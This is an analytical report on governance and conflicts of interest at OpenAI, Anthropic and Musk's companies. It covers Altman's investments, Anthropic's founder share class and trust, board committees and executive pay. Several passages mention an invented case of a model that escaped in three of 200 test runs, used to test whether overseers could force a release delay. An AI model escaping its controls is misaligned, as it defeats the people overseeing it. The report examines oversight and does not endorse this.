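Altman built much of this portfolio while running Y Combinator, and Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, puts it at hundreds of start-ups. He has pledged start-up shares as security for a JPMorgan credit line that he uses to make further investments. Boards of listed companies typically bar top executives from taking large outside stakes and pay them in the company's own shares. OpenAI did neither, so Altman could gain more from a contract's effect on the value of one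 of his start-ups than from its benefit to OpenAI.

### Helion

Helion is trying to build the world's first fusion power plant and has no revenue. Altman was a friend of its founders and first invested in about 2015. He put in another $375 million in 2021, his largest personal investment at the time. He testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal.

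OpenAI and Helion signed an agreement on future energy supplies in 2024. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. Axios' *OpenAI in talks with local fusion startup Helion* (2024) mentioned his recusal while the companies were still negotiating, which makes his account more credible. But he had already recommended Helion to the board, and OpenAI's negotiators would have known that their chief executive owned a large part of Helion.

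Altman later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, at a valuation of roughly $35 billion. On paper, this would have raised his stake from $1.7 billion to almost $11 billion. The Wall Street Journal's sources said employees who considered the request doubted whether the technology would work. Some avoided a Slack channel about the investment because they worried their comments might end up in court. OpenAI's written record of the discussion may therefore leave out some of the staff's strongest objections.

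OpenAI turned down the investment, so someone at the company was able to refuse Altman, but OpenAI has not explained how it made the decision. It obtained the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, and Helion told potential investors about this contract while raising money. The contract may cost OpenAI very little if the plants are never built, but it still lets Helion tell investors that it has a famous customer.

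In March 2026, while the companies were discussing this larger deal, Altman left Helion's board. He said he would keep his financial interest and stay out of the negotiations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (2026). He had also left the board of the nuclear company Oklo the year before, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion*. Leaving Helion's board means he no longer owes duties to both companies, but it doesn't reduce what he would gain from a deal.

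Helion raised $465 million in June at a valuation of $15.5 billion (Proctor, 2026, *Helion Announces $465-Million Funding Round to Support Fusion Energy*). At that valuation, Altman's stake would be worth more than $4 billion. Nobody outside the round can tell how much of the increase in valuation came from the OpenAI contract and how much from investors' enthusiasm for fusion.

Altman also asked SoftBank to invest in Helion while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, and SoftBank invested. It may have done so only because it liked Helion, but it also had a reason to please OpenAI's chief executive. Item 404 wouldn't cover the request, because OpenAI was not a party to the Helion investment. The board would learn of it only if Altman or someone at SoftBank mentioned it.

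### Cerebras and Reddit

Cerebras sells computing power on its own chips. Reuters put its deal with OpenAI at $10 billion, while *OpenAI Report Card* puts it at $20 billion and dates the contract to about two months after the 2025 memorandum. *OpenAI Report Card* also reports that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and board member Adam D'Angelo owned shares in Cerebras.

Altman's $3.2 million stake was less than 0.1% of his fortune, which Forbes estimated at $4 billion. Even if the stake had grown sixfold by June, as one Chinese report claimed, it would have been worth only about $20 million. He seems unlikely to have steered a $10 billion contract for that amount. The board should still have known about all three men's holdings, because together they affected who could approve the deal. It is not publicly known who recused himself or which directors voted.

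Brockman's interests also complicate Altman's recusals from other deals. In a letter to Altman, House Oversight Committee (2026) noted that Brockman had stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and in Altman's family fund. If Altman steps aside and Brockman decides instead, Brockman may stand to profit from the same investment.

Altman's testimony about Reddit suggests that OpenAI uses the word "recusal" loosely. OpenAI agreed to a content partnership with Reddit in May 2024, when Altman was one of Reddit's largest shareholders. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations. Altman replied that the board had to approve the final terms and that he "had other people in the room." He called this a standard corporate recusal. The board's approval was a real safeguard, but someone who has recused himself from a negotiation would not normally be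 in the room.

OpenAI was more open about at least one of these conflicts. When it bought Software Applications in October 2025, it disclosed that a fund associated with Altman had a passive investment in that company. It also said that two other executives had led the purchase and that the board's transaction and audit committees had approved it. It did not publish the price or the value of the fund's stake, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the deal was fair.

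### The directors' own ties

Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, is also chief executive of Sierra, a company that builds AI customer-service agents. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Sierra is one of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners". Taylor would therefore have an awkward choice if a dispute with Altman threatened the partnership, though this doesn't show that he has favoured Sierra.

D'Angelo's company Quora runs Poe, a service that offers models from OpenAI and its competitors. His reported Cerebras holding matters more for his work on the Safety and Security Committee, because a long pause in training could reduce OpenAI's demand for chips. The size of the holding is not public, and it may be too small to influence him. The mission-only rule forbids him to consider it in safety decisions, but his colleagues can watch for bias only if they know about the holding. Another director, Adebayo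 Ogunlesi, leads Global Infrastructure Partners, a BlackRock business that invests in data centres and power. AI developers are very large buyers of both.

The board formed after Altman's return assigned an audit committee to review conflicts of interest involving directors and officers, including Altman. The committee's members need to be free of the ties they examine, which could leave few people eligible at a company with this many overlapping investments.

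### The investigations

In a letter dated 8 May 2026, the House Oversight Committee gave OpenAI until 22 May to brief it on the audit committee's work and provide every document about the company's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015. The House committee said it was investigating whether nonprofits' money was inflating the value of start-ups in which executives had an interest. It also suggested that OpenAI's old board had asked Altman to leave because the board knew so little about his investments. The Wall Street Journal had reported only that the investments contributed to his dismissal.

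Four days later, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's documents before the company sold shares to the public. They were concerned that state pension funds and small investors would automatically own OpenAI shares through index funds, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*. The SEC declined to comment.

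Neither inquiry has produced a publicly known finding. *OpenAI Report Card* still listed both in the autumn without reporting a result. Altman denied that he had profited improperly, and the verdict in *Musk v. Altman* didn't settle the question. His conflicts are well documented and OpenAI managed at least some of them, but nobody has proved that he harmed the company.

### OpenAI's unpublished prospectus

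OpenAI had not published a prospectus by early December 2026. It filed one confidentially with the SEC in June (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). In September, Altman said the company was delaying its listing (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). It planned to list in 2027 but had not set a date, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). A company that files confidentially must publish its prospectus at least 15 days before it begins presenting the shares to investors.

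The Information obtained leaked details of the confidential filing. 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026) repeated them in a sensational article that describes OpenAI as Altman's personal cash machine. According to the article, 45% of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter of 2026 went to related parties, who also provided $758 million of its revenue. But accountants count large shareholders as related parties, and much of this spending went to investors such as Microsoft that also supply computing power, so readers can infer very little about Altman's own holdings from the percentage.

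If OpenAI publishes its prospectus in 2027, the three-year rule should cover the 2024 Helion agreement, but not necessarily Reddit, Stripe or Cerebras.

### Deals among Musk's companies

Musk often controls or leads the companies on both sides of a deal. In March 2025 xAI bought the social network X when he controlled both. In January 2026 Tesla agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI. In a non-binding vote two months earlier, more Tesla shareholders had voted for such an investment than against it, though many abstained. SpaceX then bought xAI in February in a share exchange that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion.

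When a founder owns part of both companies in an acquisition, whether he gains from an unfair price depends on his stake in each. Suppose he owns 40% of the buyer and 50% of the target, and the buyer overpays by $10 billion in cash. He loses $4 billion through the buyer and gains $5 billion through the target, so he is $1 billion better off at the other shareholders' expense. If he owned 40% of both, he would neither gain nor lose. Directors reviewing such a deal need to know both percentages. If the companies have no market price, as SpaceX and xAI did not in February, the directors also need someone other than the founder to value them.

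These deals are large enough that Tesla has to disclose its part in them, and SpaceX has faced the same rules since it listed in June. A conflict can also arise without a deal to disclose. In 2024, CNBC reported on emails from Nvidia indicating that Musk had redirected thousands of AI chips reserved for Tesla to X and xAI. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to turn them on at the time. If so, Tesla may have lost nothing, but its directors should have made the decision because the chips went to companies in which Tesla then had no stake.

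Musk's companies disclose more than OpenAI does about their leader's investments. Musk's main holdings are in the companies he runs, and the listed ones have to report his shares, whereas Altman's wealth is spread across start-ups that publish very little.

### Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers

Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic and sell it computing power, and Google also competes with it. These conflicts of interest involve the company rather than its executives' private investments, but they affect how costly it would be to delay a model. Anthropic had to file its main contracts with its application to list its shares, because securities rules require companies to publish important agreements, even those with unrelated parties.

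*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Amazon's funding depends partly on how much computing capacity Anthropic takes, and its contract caps its stake at 12%. Broadcom, another supplier, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt instead of cash rent for chips. The debt carries 9% annual interest, or 13% during a breach.

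These arrangements make sense because Anthropic needs more chips than it could easily pay for in cash, and a supplier that owns its shares wants it to succeed. But if a delayed release caused Anthropic to miss a revenue target, the company could lose funding as well as sales. Even an executive who owned no Google or Amazon shares would then have a strong reason to argue against the delay.

Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets, many of the prices and some of the terms on which debt converts into shares. SEC rules allow this for information that a company treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors. Outsiders therefore can't work out whether a two-month delay would put the $30 billion at risk, but Anthropic's directors can because they are entitled to read the full contracts.

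## Can Anthropic's trust and board check its founders?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects most of Anthropic's directors. To get an expensive delay, those directors would have to impose it on the company's seven co-founders, who include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, who chairs the board. When Anthropic created the trust in 2023, it was mainly worried about pressure from investors. Just before listing its shares in November 2026, the company gave the founders extra votes, which protect them from investors but also make them harder for the trust to oppose.

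### Five classes of stock

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. The company has five classes of common stock. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class N shares, whose holders include Google and Amazon, have no vote on most matters, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's analysis of the prospectus in his newsletter, thezvi. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on a few special matters, and the trust keeps its Class T stock.

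The founders' extra votes come from a single Class F share held by Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders. Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus that this share always carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. Only Class A and Class N shares entitle their owners to part of the profits.

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of them can direct it. Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company and that the other founders each owned about the same. Four founders who together own roughly 8% of the company can therefore outvote everybody else. Amodei can't do this alone, so he has less power than Elon Musk at SpaceX or Mark Zuckerberg at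 Meta, but he and his sister need only two more votes from cofounders who left OpenAI with them in 2020.

If the founders can't agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). For example, if the other shareholders support a proposal by 60% to 40%, the founders' 50.1% splits the same way and the proposal passes with 60%.

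The Class F share was a late addition. The Legal 500 compared the seven drafts of the prospectus and found that the first had no founder share and left control with the trust. The table shows who decides what now that the company has listed.

| Decision | Who decides | What the trust can do |
|---|---|---|
| Electing the four Class T directors | The trust | Elect and remove them |
| Electing the other three directors | Class F and Class A holders, so in practice the founders | Nothing directly |
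| Dismissing the chief executive | The board | Replace its directors if they refuse |
| Selling the company | The board, then the stockholders, so the founders can block a sale | Act through its directors |
| Changing or overruling the trust | The founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz | Not reported |

The prospectus warns investors that the structure could make it harder to take over the company or remove directors, and that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders (UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, citing CNBC).

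### Could the board dismiss Dario Amodei?

The trust's directors hold four of the seven seats, so they could dismiss Amodei by four votes to three if they all agreed. The Amodeis hold two of the other three seats, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that the company had yet to name a director for the third. If one of the trust's directors had doubts, the trust could replace that director and wait for another vote.

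The trust may not fully control all four seats. The prospectus says the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove these directors, and Mowshowitz calls one of the seats "trickier" than the rest. If anyone else has a say over that seat, the trust can be sure of only three of the seven votes.

Before the listing, the trust's directors also faced a charter rule under which some decisions could need approval from either 61% of the directors or a director elected by certain investors, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026). Four of seven directors, or 57%, would fall short of that threshold. A private agreement listed the decisions covered, so outsiders could not tell whether dismissing the chief executive was among them. The rule may have ended with the listing, since the new board has no seat reserved for those investors.

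Amodei might also keep a lot of power after being dismissed. According to The Straits Times, founders can lose their membership of Founder LLC if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are removed for "cause". If the board dismissed him without cause, he would apparently keep his vote in Founder LLC. The founders also control the election for his board seat, so they could keep re-electing him. Sam Altman had neither advantage when OpenAI's board dismissed him in 2023.

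### Who can overrule the trust?

Anthropic's stockholders have always been able to change the trust without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch". The lawyers who designed the trust described it as a failsafe that protects stockholders from the trustees, and said the required majority would grow over time.

Reports give the size of that majority as either 75% or 85%. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, before November 2025 stockholders could change the trust with 75% of the votes, not counting Class T and non-voting preferred shares. A second route involved majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock. The earlier reports of an 85% vote are compatible with this because the lawyers had said the threshold would rise, so 85% most likely replaced 75%.

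If removing the trust required 85% of the votes, anyone with more than 15% could have blocked it. The founders each owned slightly less than 2% of the company in early 2026, or almost 14% together. Non-voting shares did not count, so the founders' share of the votes was probably higher. Investors would therefore have found it very hard to remove the trust against the founders' wishes.

Anthropic has since redesigned its share classes, so neither figure necessarily still applies. The Straits Times and Financial Express describe the new classes in detail but don't give a threshold for overruling the trust. Mowshowitz writes that the founders can overrule it if they are joined by the employees, whose Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

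This matters more than the percentage. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, employees could only threaten to resign, but Anthropic's employees could help the founders overrule the trust that elected the directors. They might also refuse, because employees who have pledged a large part of their wealth to charity may care about Anthropic's mission more than most shareholders do. If the founders need their votes, the employees can protect the trust by withholding them.

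### Is a kill switch a good idea?

Jesse Fried, who co-wrote *Pay without Performance*, and Idan Reiter think it is. Critics of bodies like the trust usually worry that they will be too timid. Fried and Reiter worry that, because these bodies answer to nobody, they may also do too much and harm both investors and the mission.

Their main example is the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a separate board controlled by independent directors, who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect Ben & Jerry's social mission. The arrangement worked quietly for about twenty years. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market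 value. In 2022, against the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently.

Fried and Reiter see Altman's dismissal as a second example, since it nearly wiped out OpenAI's investors and most of the directors ended up leaving. They argue that Anthropic's kill switch discourages the trust from going too far. They think stockholders probably wouldn't use it if humanity were truly in danger, because they would either agree with the trust or fear public criticism and government intervention.

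This argument assumes outsiders could tell whether the trust was being reasonable, but safety disputes are often unclear. In the invented case of a model that escaped in three of 200 test runs, the founders might sincerely think a two-month delay was absurd. The argument also concerns investors, who held the switch under the old charter. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders now hold part of it, although the trust is supposed to be able to check them. Fried and Reiter have only two failures to draw on, and Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes they discuss.

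### What happens when the founders leave?

The Class F share has no expiry date. Its power passes to the remaining founders as others leave, so if only three were left, two of them could direct 50.1% of the votes. If there are fewer than three members for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them (International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*). The founders' control would therefore end about a year and a half after membership fell below three. The Straits Times reports that the founders' successors also count towards the minimum, so this control could last much longer than the founders' own careers.

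After that, the board will split into three groups that serve three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year, which slows a hostile takeover. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on. The trust may therefore be strongest after the founders it was meant to balance have left. Anthropic has also planned for the Class T stock disappearing or passing to someone who doesn't share its mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit.

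### The trustees

Anthropic chose the first five trustees. Since then, the serving trustees have chosen new ones for one-year terms, after consulting the company. The trustees' independence from Anthropic therefore depends partly on how much weight they give its advice. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the trustees should have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

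| Trustee | Background | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Global health | Since 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a research organisation | 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety research | 2023 to 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of the charity Evidence Action | From 2023; left by January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US | From 2023; left by January 2026 |
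| Richard Fontaine | National security | Since 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former judge on California's Supreme Court | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |

The trust has often had vacant seats. It had three members in January 2026 and again in August. CNA has since reported the appointment of a former Harvard dean of science, which would bring the total to four.

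The trust has also lost the trustees who knew most about AI safety. One of them, Christiano, now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, reviewed the trust when its members were Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke. He thought they could cover foreign policy and economic disruption well, but was less confident about the risk of losing control of AI. Trustees mainly choose directors, so they don't need to know how to test a model, but it is difficult for them to judge whether a director understands a danger if they don't understand it themselves.

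A trustee who hopes for a senior position at Anthropic also has a reason not to annoy the people who could offer it. Anthropic (2026) announced Cuéllar's appointment as a trustee on 21 January, and in August he left to become the company's chief global affairs officer. He may have behaved perfectly well as a trustee, and the date he began discussing the job isn't public. Barring trustees from owning shares doesn't remove the incentive, but a waiting period before a former trustee could join the company would reduce it.

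### A slow path to a majority

The trust was slow to use its main power, electing directors. Under the original plan, it would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, reaching three in May 2027 or as soon as Anthropic had raised $6 billion. In 2024 TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reported that the company had raised $7 billion in the previous year. If all of that money counted toward the $6 billion, the trust had the right to elect a majority about two years before Anthropic announced one. That announcement came on 14 April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan.

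Even then, the majority was not fully independent of management. Fried and Reiter list the four trust-appointed directors that month as Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, software executive Jay Kreps and Daniela Amodei. If they are right, the trust's majority depended on Amodei, a founder who works for the chief executive. Kreps left on 22 May, and Kingston had still seen no timetable for replacing him when he reviewed the trust later in the year. By Fried and Reiter's count, Kreps's departure left only two trust-appointed outsiders on a board of six.

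The prospectus describes a better arrangement. Daniela Amodei now holds one of the seats that the founders and public shareholders elect, so the trust can give all four of its own seats to outsiders.

### What are the trustees told?

The trustees' clearest right to information has little to do with safety. The charter that Fried and Reiter examined gave the trust five days' notice of certain major transactions. They contrast this with the OpenAI Foundation, which can veto such transactions. They describe no right to notice of a model's launch. They are inconsistent about whether the trust could veto a change to Anthropic's public purpose. They list this power in a table, but they write in the text that the trust lacks it.

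The trustees hear more than this in practice. They often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety, according to Weinberg and Pau. This may be more useful than a formal notice, because they can ask questions and watch how the directors they elected behave. But if their attendance is only a custom, the company could stop inviting them during a dispute, when they would need the information most.

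Anthropic's trustees can reportedly ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models, and they approve the choice of reviewer. An outside reviewer could tell them things that executives had overlooked or played down. The trustees also reportedly receive regular safety briefings. However, this role in reviewing risk seems to come from the company's safety policy, not its charter, and Anthropic can rewrite the policy. It did so in February 2026, when it said it would no longer pause work on a dangerous model if a competitor had released one that was comparable or better.

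In the invented case, the trustees might learn about the three escapes if they attended the right meeting or requested a review in time. Otherwise they would depend on the directors, who have a legal right to see the company's records but may not be free to share everything with the trust.

### The board and its committees

When Anthropic filed its prospectus, its safety and risk committee had two members, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Narasimhan runs a drug company, so he is used to deciding whether a product's benefits justify its risks. Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors before he worked in the White House. Neither is an AI researcher, while two of the five members of OpenAI's committee are. With two members, Anthropic's committee can't settle a disagreement by a vote, and Narasimhan also has a very large company to run.

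The trust's ties to the committee may be weaker than its board majority suggests. Fried and Reiter list Liddell as a director elected by the common stockholders in April 2026, so the trust had probably chosen only one of the committee's two members. Reuters named the members but did not say whether they can stop a release or only advise the full board.

Most of Anthropic's directors are independent, as are all members of its audit and pay committees, according to Financial Express. Anthropic uses its exemption as a controlled company only for the nominating committee. Daniela Amodei's membership of that committee gives her little extra power over board elections, because the trust fills four seats and the founders already control the other three. But nominating committees usually also recommend which directors serve on other committees, so she may have a say in who oversees safety.

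She also chairs the board, a role that normally carries a lot of influence over the agenda. As lead independent director, Hastings is the obvious person to bring the outside directors together without the Amodeis. Whether he does so regularly is not publicly known.

### Would the trust oppose the founders?

The best argument for the trust is that people with no shares in Anthropic can choose most of its directors, and neither the founders nor investors can vote those directors out in an ordinary election. SpaceX and Meta have nothing comparable. *What should I say publicly about accountability*, an online post by a business ethics professor, describes the trust as the best mechanism left for holding an AI company's leaders to their mission, but warns that the founders' control might in effect surpass the trust's once the company is listed.

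Critics doubt that the trust would use its power. Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitored AI companies' safety practices, complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked. This part of the criticism is weaker now that the trust has a majority, but there is still no public record of the trust removing a director or rejecting a candidate whom the founders wanted. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

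The trust's legal duties don't force it to take a stand either. Its purposes are the same as Anthropic's, so the trustees may balance the public's interests against profit however they like. By contrast, OpenAI's directors must ignore profit in safety decisions, and attorneys general can intervene if the OpenAI Foundation neglects its mission. Anthropic's trust is not a charity. The company and stockholders who have owned enough shares for long enough can enforce its terms, but members of the public cannot.

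During the crisis at OpenAI in 2023, investors and clients asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. According to TIME, he told them it couldn't. His answer would have reassured anyone who feared that a board might wreck the company, but it is less comforting to those who want the board to be able to dismiss the chief executive.

Anthropic has made some sacrifices for safety. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and its prospectus says it decided not to develop image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. These decisions suggest that the founders take safety seriously, but they are little help in judging the trust's power, because nothing suggests that the founders had to be forced to make them.

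## What do pay and shareholdings reveal about incentives?

Anthropic's listing showed how much its founders stand to gain or lose from the decisions that the trust and the board are supposed to check. Dario Amodei's pay for 2025 was $17.96 million. At the public offering price, a 1% move in the share price changes the value of his reported holding by about $204 million. A committee that looked only at his pay would miss most of his financial interest in the company's decisions.

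### The disclosure rules

The SEC requires a listed company to report what it pays its chief executive, its chief financial officer and its three other highest-paid executive officers. The main table covers salary, bonus, shares, options and benefits such as private flights. The company must also list unvested awards, which the executive does not yet fully own, and explain what executives would receive if they left. A separate table gives the shareholdings of directors, top executives and anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting shares.

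Private companies don't have to publish pay or shareholdings. A nonprofit has to publish a yearly tax return, Form 990, which lists the pay of its directors, officers and best-paid employees, including what related companies pay them.

| Information | Listed company | Private company | Nonprofit's tax return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top executives' pay | Yes | No | Yes |
| Awards that have not vested | Yes | No | Not itemised |
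| Shares that executives own | Yes | No | No |
| Directors' pay | Yes | No | Yes |
| Insiders' share trades | Yes, usually within two business days | No | No |

### What Anthropic paid the Amodeis

Anthropic's prospectus gave the public its first detailed view of executive pay at the company. Financial Express broke down the 2025 figures:

| Component | Dario Amodei | Daniela Amodei |
|---|---|---|
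| Salary | $654,167 | $654,167 |
| Restricted stock units | $9.26 million | $9.26 million |
| Stock options | $4.03 million | $4.03 million |
| Personal security and transport | $2.75 million | $1.29 million |
| Share buyback | $1.15 million | $1.15 million |
| Private flights | $97,055 | None |
| **Total, with small items** | **$17.96 million** | **$16.41 million** |

NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic pays its executives mostly in equity to keep them at the company and to align their incentives with long-term shareholder value. The company's public purpose is broader than shareholder value, so a safety committee can't assume that this pay also rewards caution.

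Each sibling's salary rose from $700,000 to $915,000 in January 2026 and to $1.38 million in July. Each also received 1,431,490 options and 2,374,010 RSUs in February and another 537,430 RSUs in July.

The RSUs from both years would pay out only if Anthropic's registration for the share sale took effect. Each Amodei had about 4.6 million of these units, including 1,717,000 from 2025, with a total value of $384 million at the offer price of $83. Start-ups often use this condition because staff might otherwise owe tax on shares they cannot sell. The condition still gave the Amodeis, as chief executive and president, a personal reason to go ahead with the listing while OpenAI was postponing its own because of safety concerns.

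### Why the pay table understates the incentive

The table values each award on the day the company grants it, so the 1,717,000 RSUs that Amodei received in June 2025 appear as $9.26 million. They were worth about $30 million by the end of that year and $143 million at the offer price.

The table can also leave out a large award. Anthropic reported paying its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, only $720,250 in 2025, because he received no new shares or options that year. But when he joined in 2024, the company granted him 14 million options to buy shares at $1.30 each. He had exercised very few of them by the end of 2025, and if the rest all vested, he would gain about $1.1 billion at the offer price. His 2025 pay therefore understates his financial interest in a release date by a factor of more than a thousand.

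Listed companies eventually have to publish a figure that addresses part of this problem. Their annual proxy statements, which they send to shareholders before a vote, report "compensation actually paid", which includes changes in the value of unvested awards. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025* compares this figure with the one in the ordinary pay table for Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet. The table put his 2025 pay at $10.9 million, including $8.8 million for security, while the adjusted figure was $213.9 million. Neither measure includes changes in the value of shares that an executive already owns outright, which make up most of a founder's wealth.

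### What a 1% move is worth

The ownership table fills this gap. Financial Express took the founders' holdings on 30 September 2026 from the amended prospectus, which put Dario Amodei's at 245,259,100 shares. At the offer price:

245,259,100 × $83 ≈ $20.4 billion

1% of $20.4 billion ≈ $204 million

A 1% move in the share price changes the value of his current holding by about 11 times his 2025 pay. If he gives away four-fifths of his shares, as he has pledged, the same move would change the value of the rest by about $41 million, which is still more than twice his 2025 pay.

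Share prices can move much more than 1%. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026), Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $97. Amodei's reported holding lost $3.6 billion in value between the first trade and the last, but was still worth $3.4 billion more at the close than at the offer price.

The $20.4 billion may overstate what Amodei owns. The SEC's ownership table mainly measures control, so it counts shares that a person can vote or will soon be able to acquire. Amodei's total includes some options and RSUs, as well as shares he votes on behalf of other owners. The error is probably small, because the other six founders reported between 241 million and 244 million shares each. BusinessToday reported that each founder planned to sell about $260 million of stock in the offering, little more than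 1% of a holding this size.

All seven founders made the same pledge. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* valued the pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. The founders have yet to give away most of this money. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe."

A founder who keeps the pledge may care no less about the share price. A 1% fall would take about $163 million from the causes Amodei plans to support. If he thinks that money would save lives, he may mind losing it more than losing $41 million of his own. The pledge makes greed a less likely motive for hurrying a release, but a generous founder could still hurry one to protect the money for those causes, which would feel much more respectable.

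These figures also don't measure how much a founder minds a loss. A founder with $20 billion can lose $204 million without changing how he lives, and may care more about beating OpenAI or being right about AI. A fall in the share price could matter more to a manager with $3 million of shares who hopes to buy a house. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so they have reason to worry about anything that might lower the price before then. The safety committee also hears from these employees, or from executives who rely on their work.

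### Pay and shares of the overseers

Until September 2026, Anthropic had no formal policy for paying outside directors. In 2025 it reported paying only one, Jay Kreps, who received $200,000 in cash. Financial Express reports that under the new policy, each outside director receives $100,000 a year in cash and, from the 2027 annual meeting, $325,000 a year in stock. Committee chairs receive another $30,000.

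Vas Narasimhan, who is chief executive of Novartis, chairs the compensation committee, which would bring his yearly total to $455,000. He also sits on the safety and risk committee, so when executives ask him to approve a release, he should know what they would lose from a delay. A 3% fall in the share price would reduce one year's stock award by less than $10,000, too little to influence someone in his position. Directors may own other shares, which the ownership table would include. A less wealthy director might also be reluctant to risk a seat that pays more than $400,000 a year.

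Anthropic's trustees receive $400,000 a year in cash, and the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, receives $425,000. Their pay may not depend on Anthropic's profits or actions, and they may not buy or hold its shares. These rules mean trustees have no personal stake in the share price, but they may still want to keep a well-paid position. The trustees choose new trustees, which makes it harder for the company to use the fee as a reward.

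Anthropic also paid the trust $8.4 million in the first nine months of 2026. Fees for five trustees over that period would have come to about $1.5 million, and the trust had fewer than five. The rest could pay for staff and advisers, which would make the trustees less dependent on Anthropic's executives for information. How the trust spent the money is not publicly known.

Shah will also be one of the first managers of the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a role that the ban on shareholdings doesn't address. The company plans to dedicate 5% of its shares to the fund. At the offering's valuation of about $1.5 trillion, those shares would be worth about $75 billion, and a 1% fall in the share price would cost the fund about $750 million. Shah would not lose any of his own money, but the trust he chairs may have to support a costly delay that would make the charity he helps run poorer. The OpenAI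 Foundation has a similar problem on a larger scale because of its stake in OpenAI's business.

### What OpenAI's tax return shows

Far less is public about OpenAI's directors. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists what each of them received:

| Member of the Safety and Security Committee | Pay in 2024 | Joined the board |
|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | $140,000 | Before 2024 |
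| Nicole Seligman | $127,500 | March 2024 |
| Paul Nakasone | $99,030 | June 2024 |
| Zico Kolter | $53,494 | August 2024 |

All of these directors' pay came from organisations related to the nonprofit, although the return records them as working five hours a week for the nonprofit and none for those organisations. OpenAI's business side was therefore paying the people whose job was to supervise it on the nonprofit's behalf. This is common in corporate groups, and the sums are modest for experienced directors, but it would be a weakness in a serious dispute between the nonprofit and the business. Paul Christiano joined too late to appear in this return.

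The form has no table of shareholdings. OpenAI stated on its website in 2023 that its independent directors held no equity in the company. It is unclear whether that is still true after the 2025 restructuring, which replaced the old investment structure with ordinary shares.

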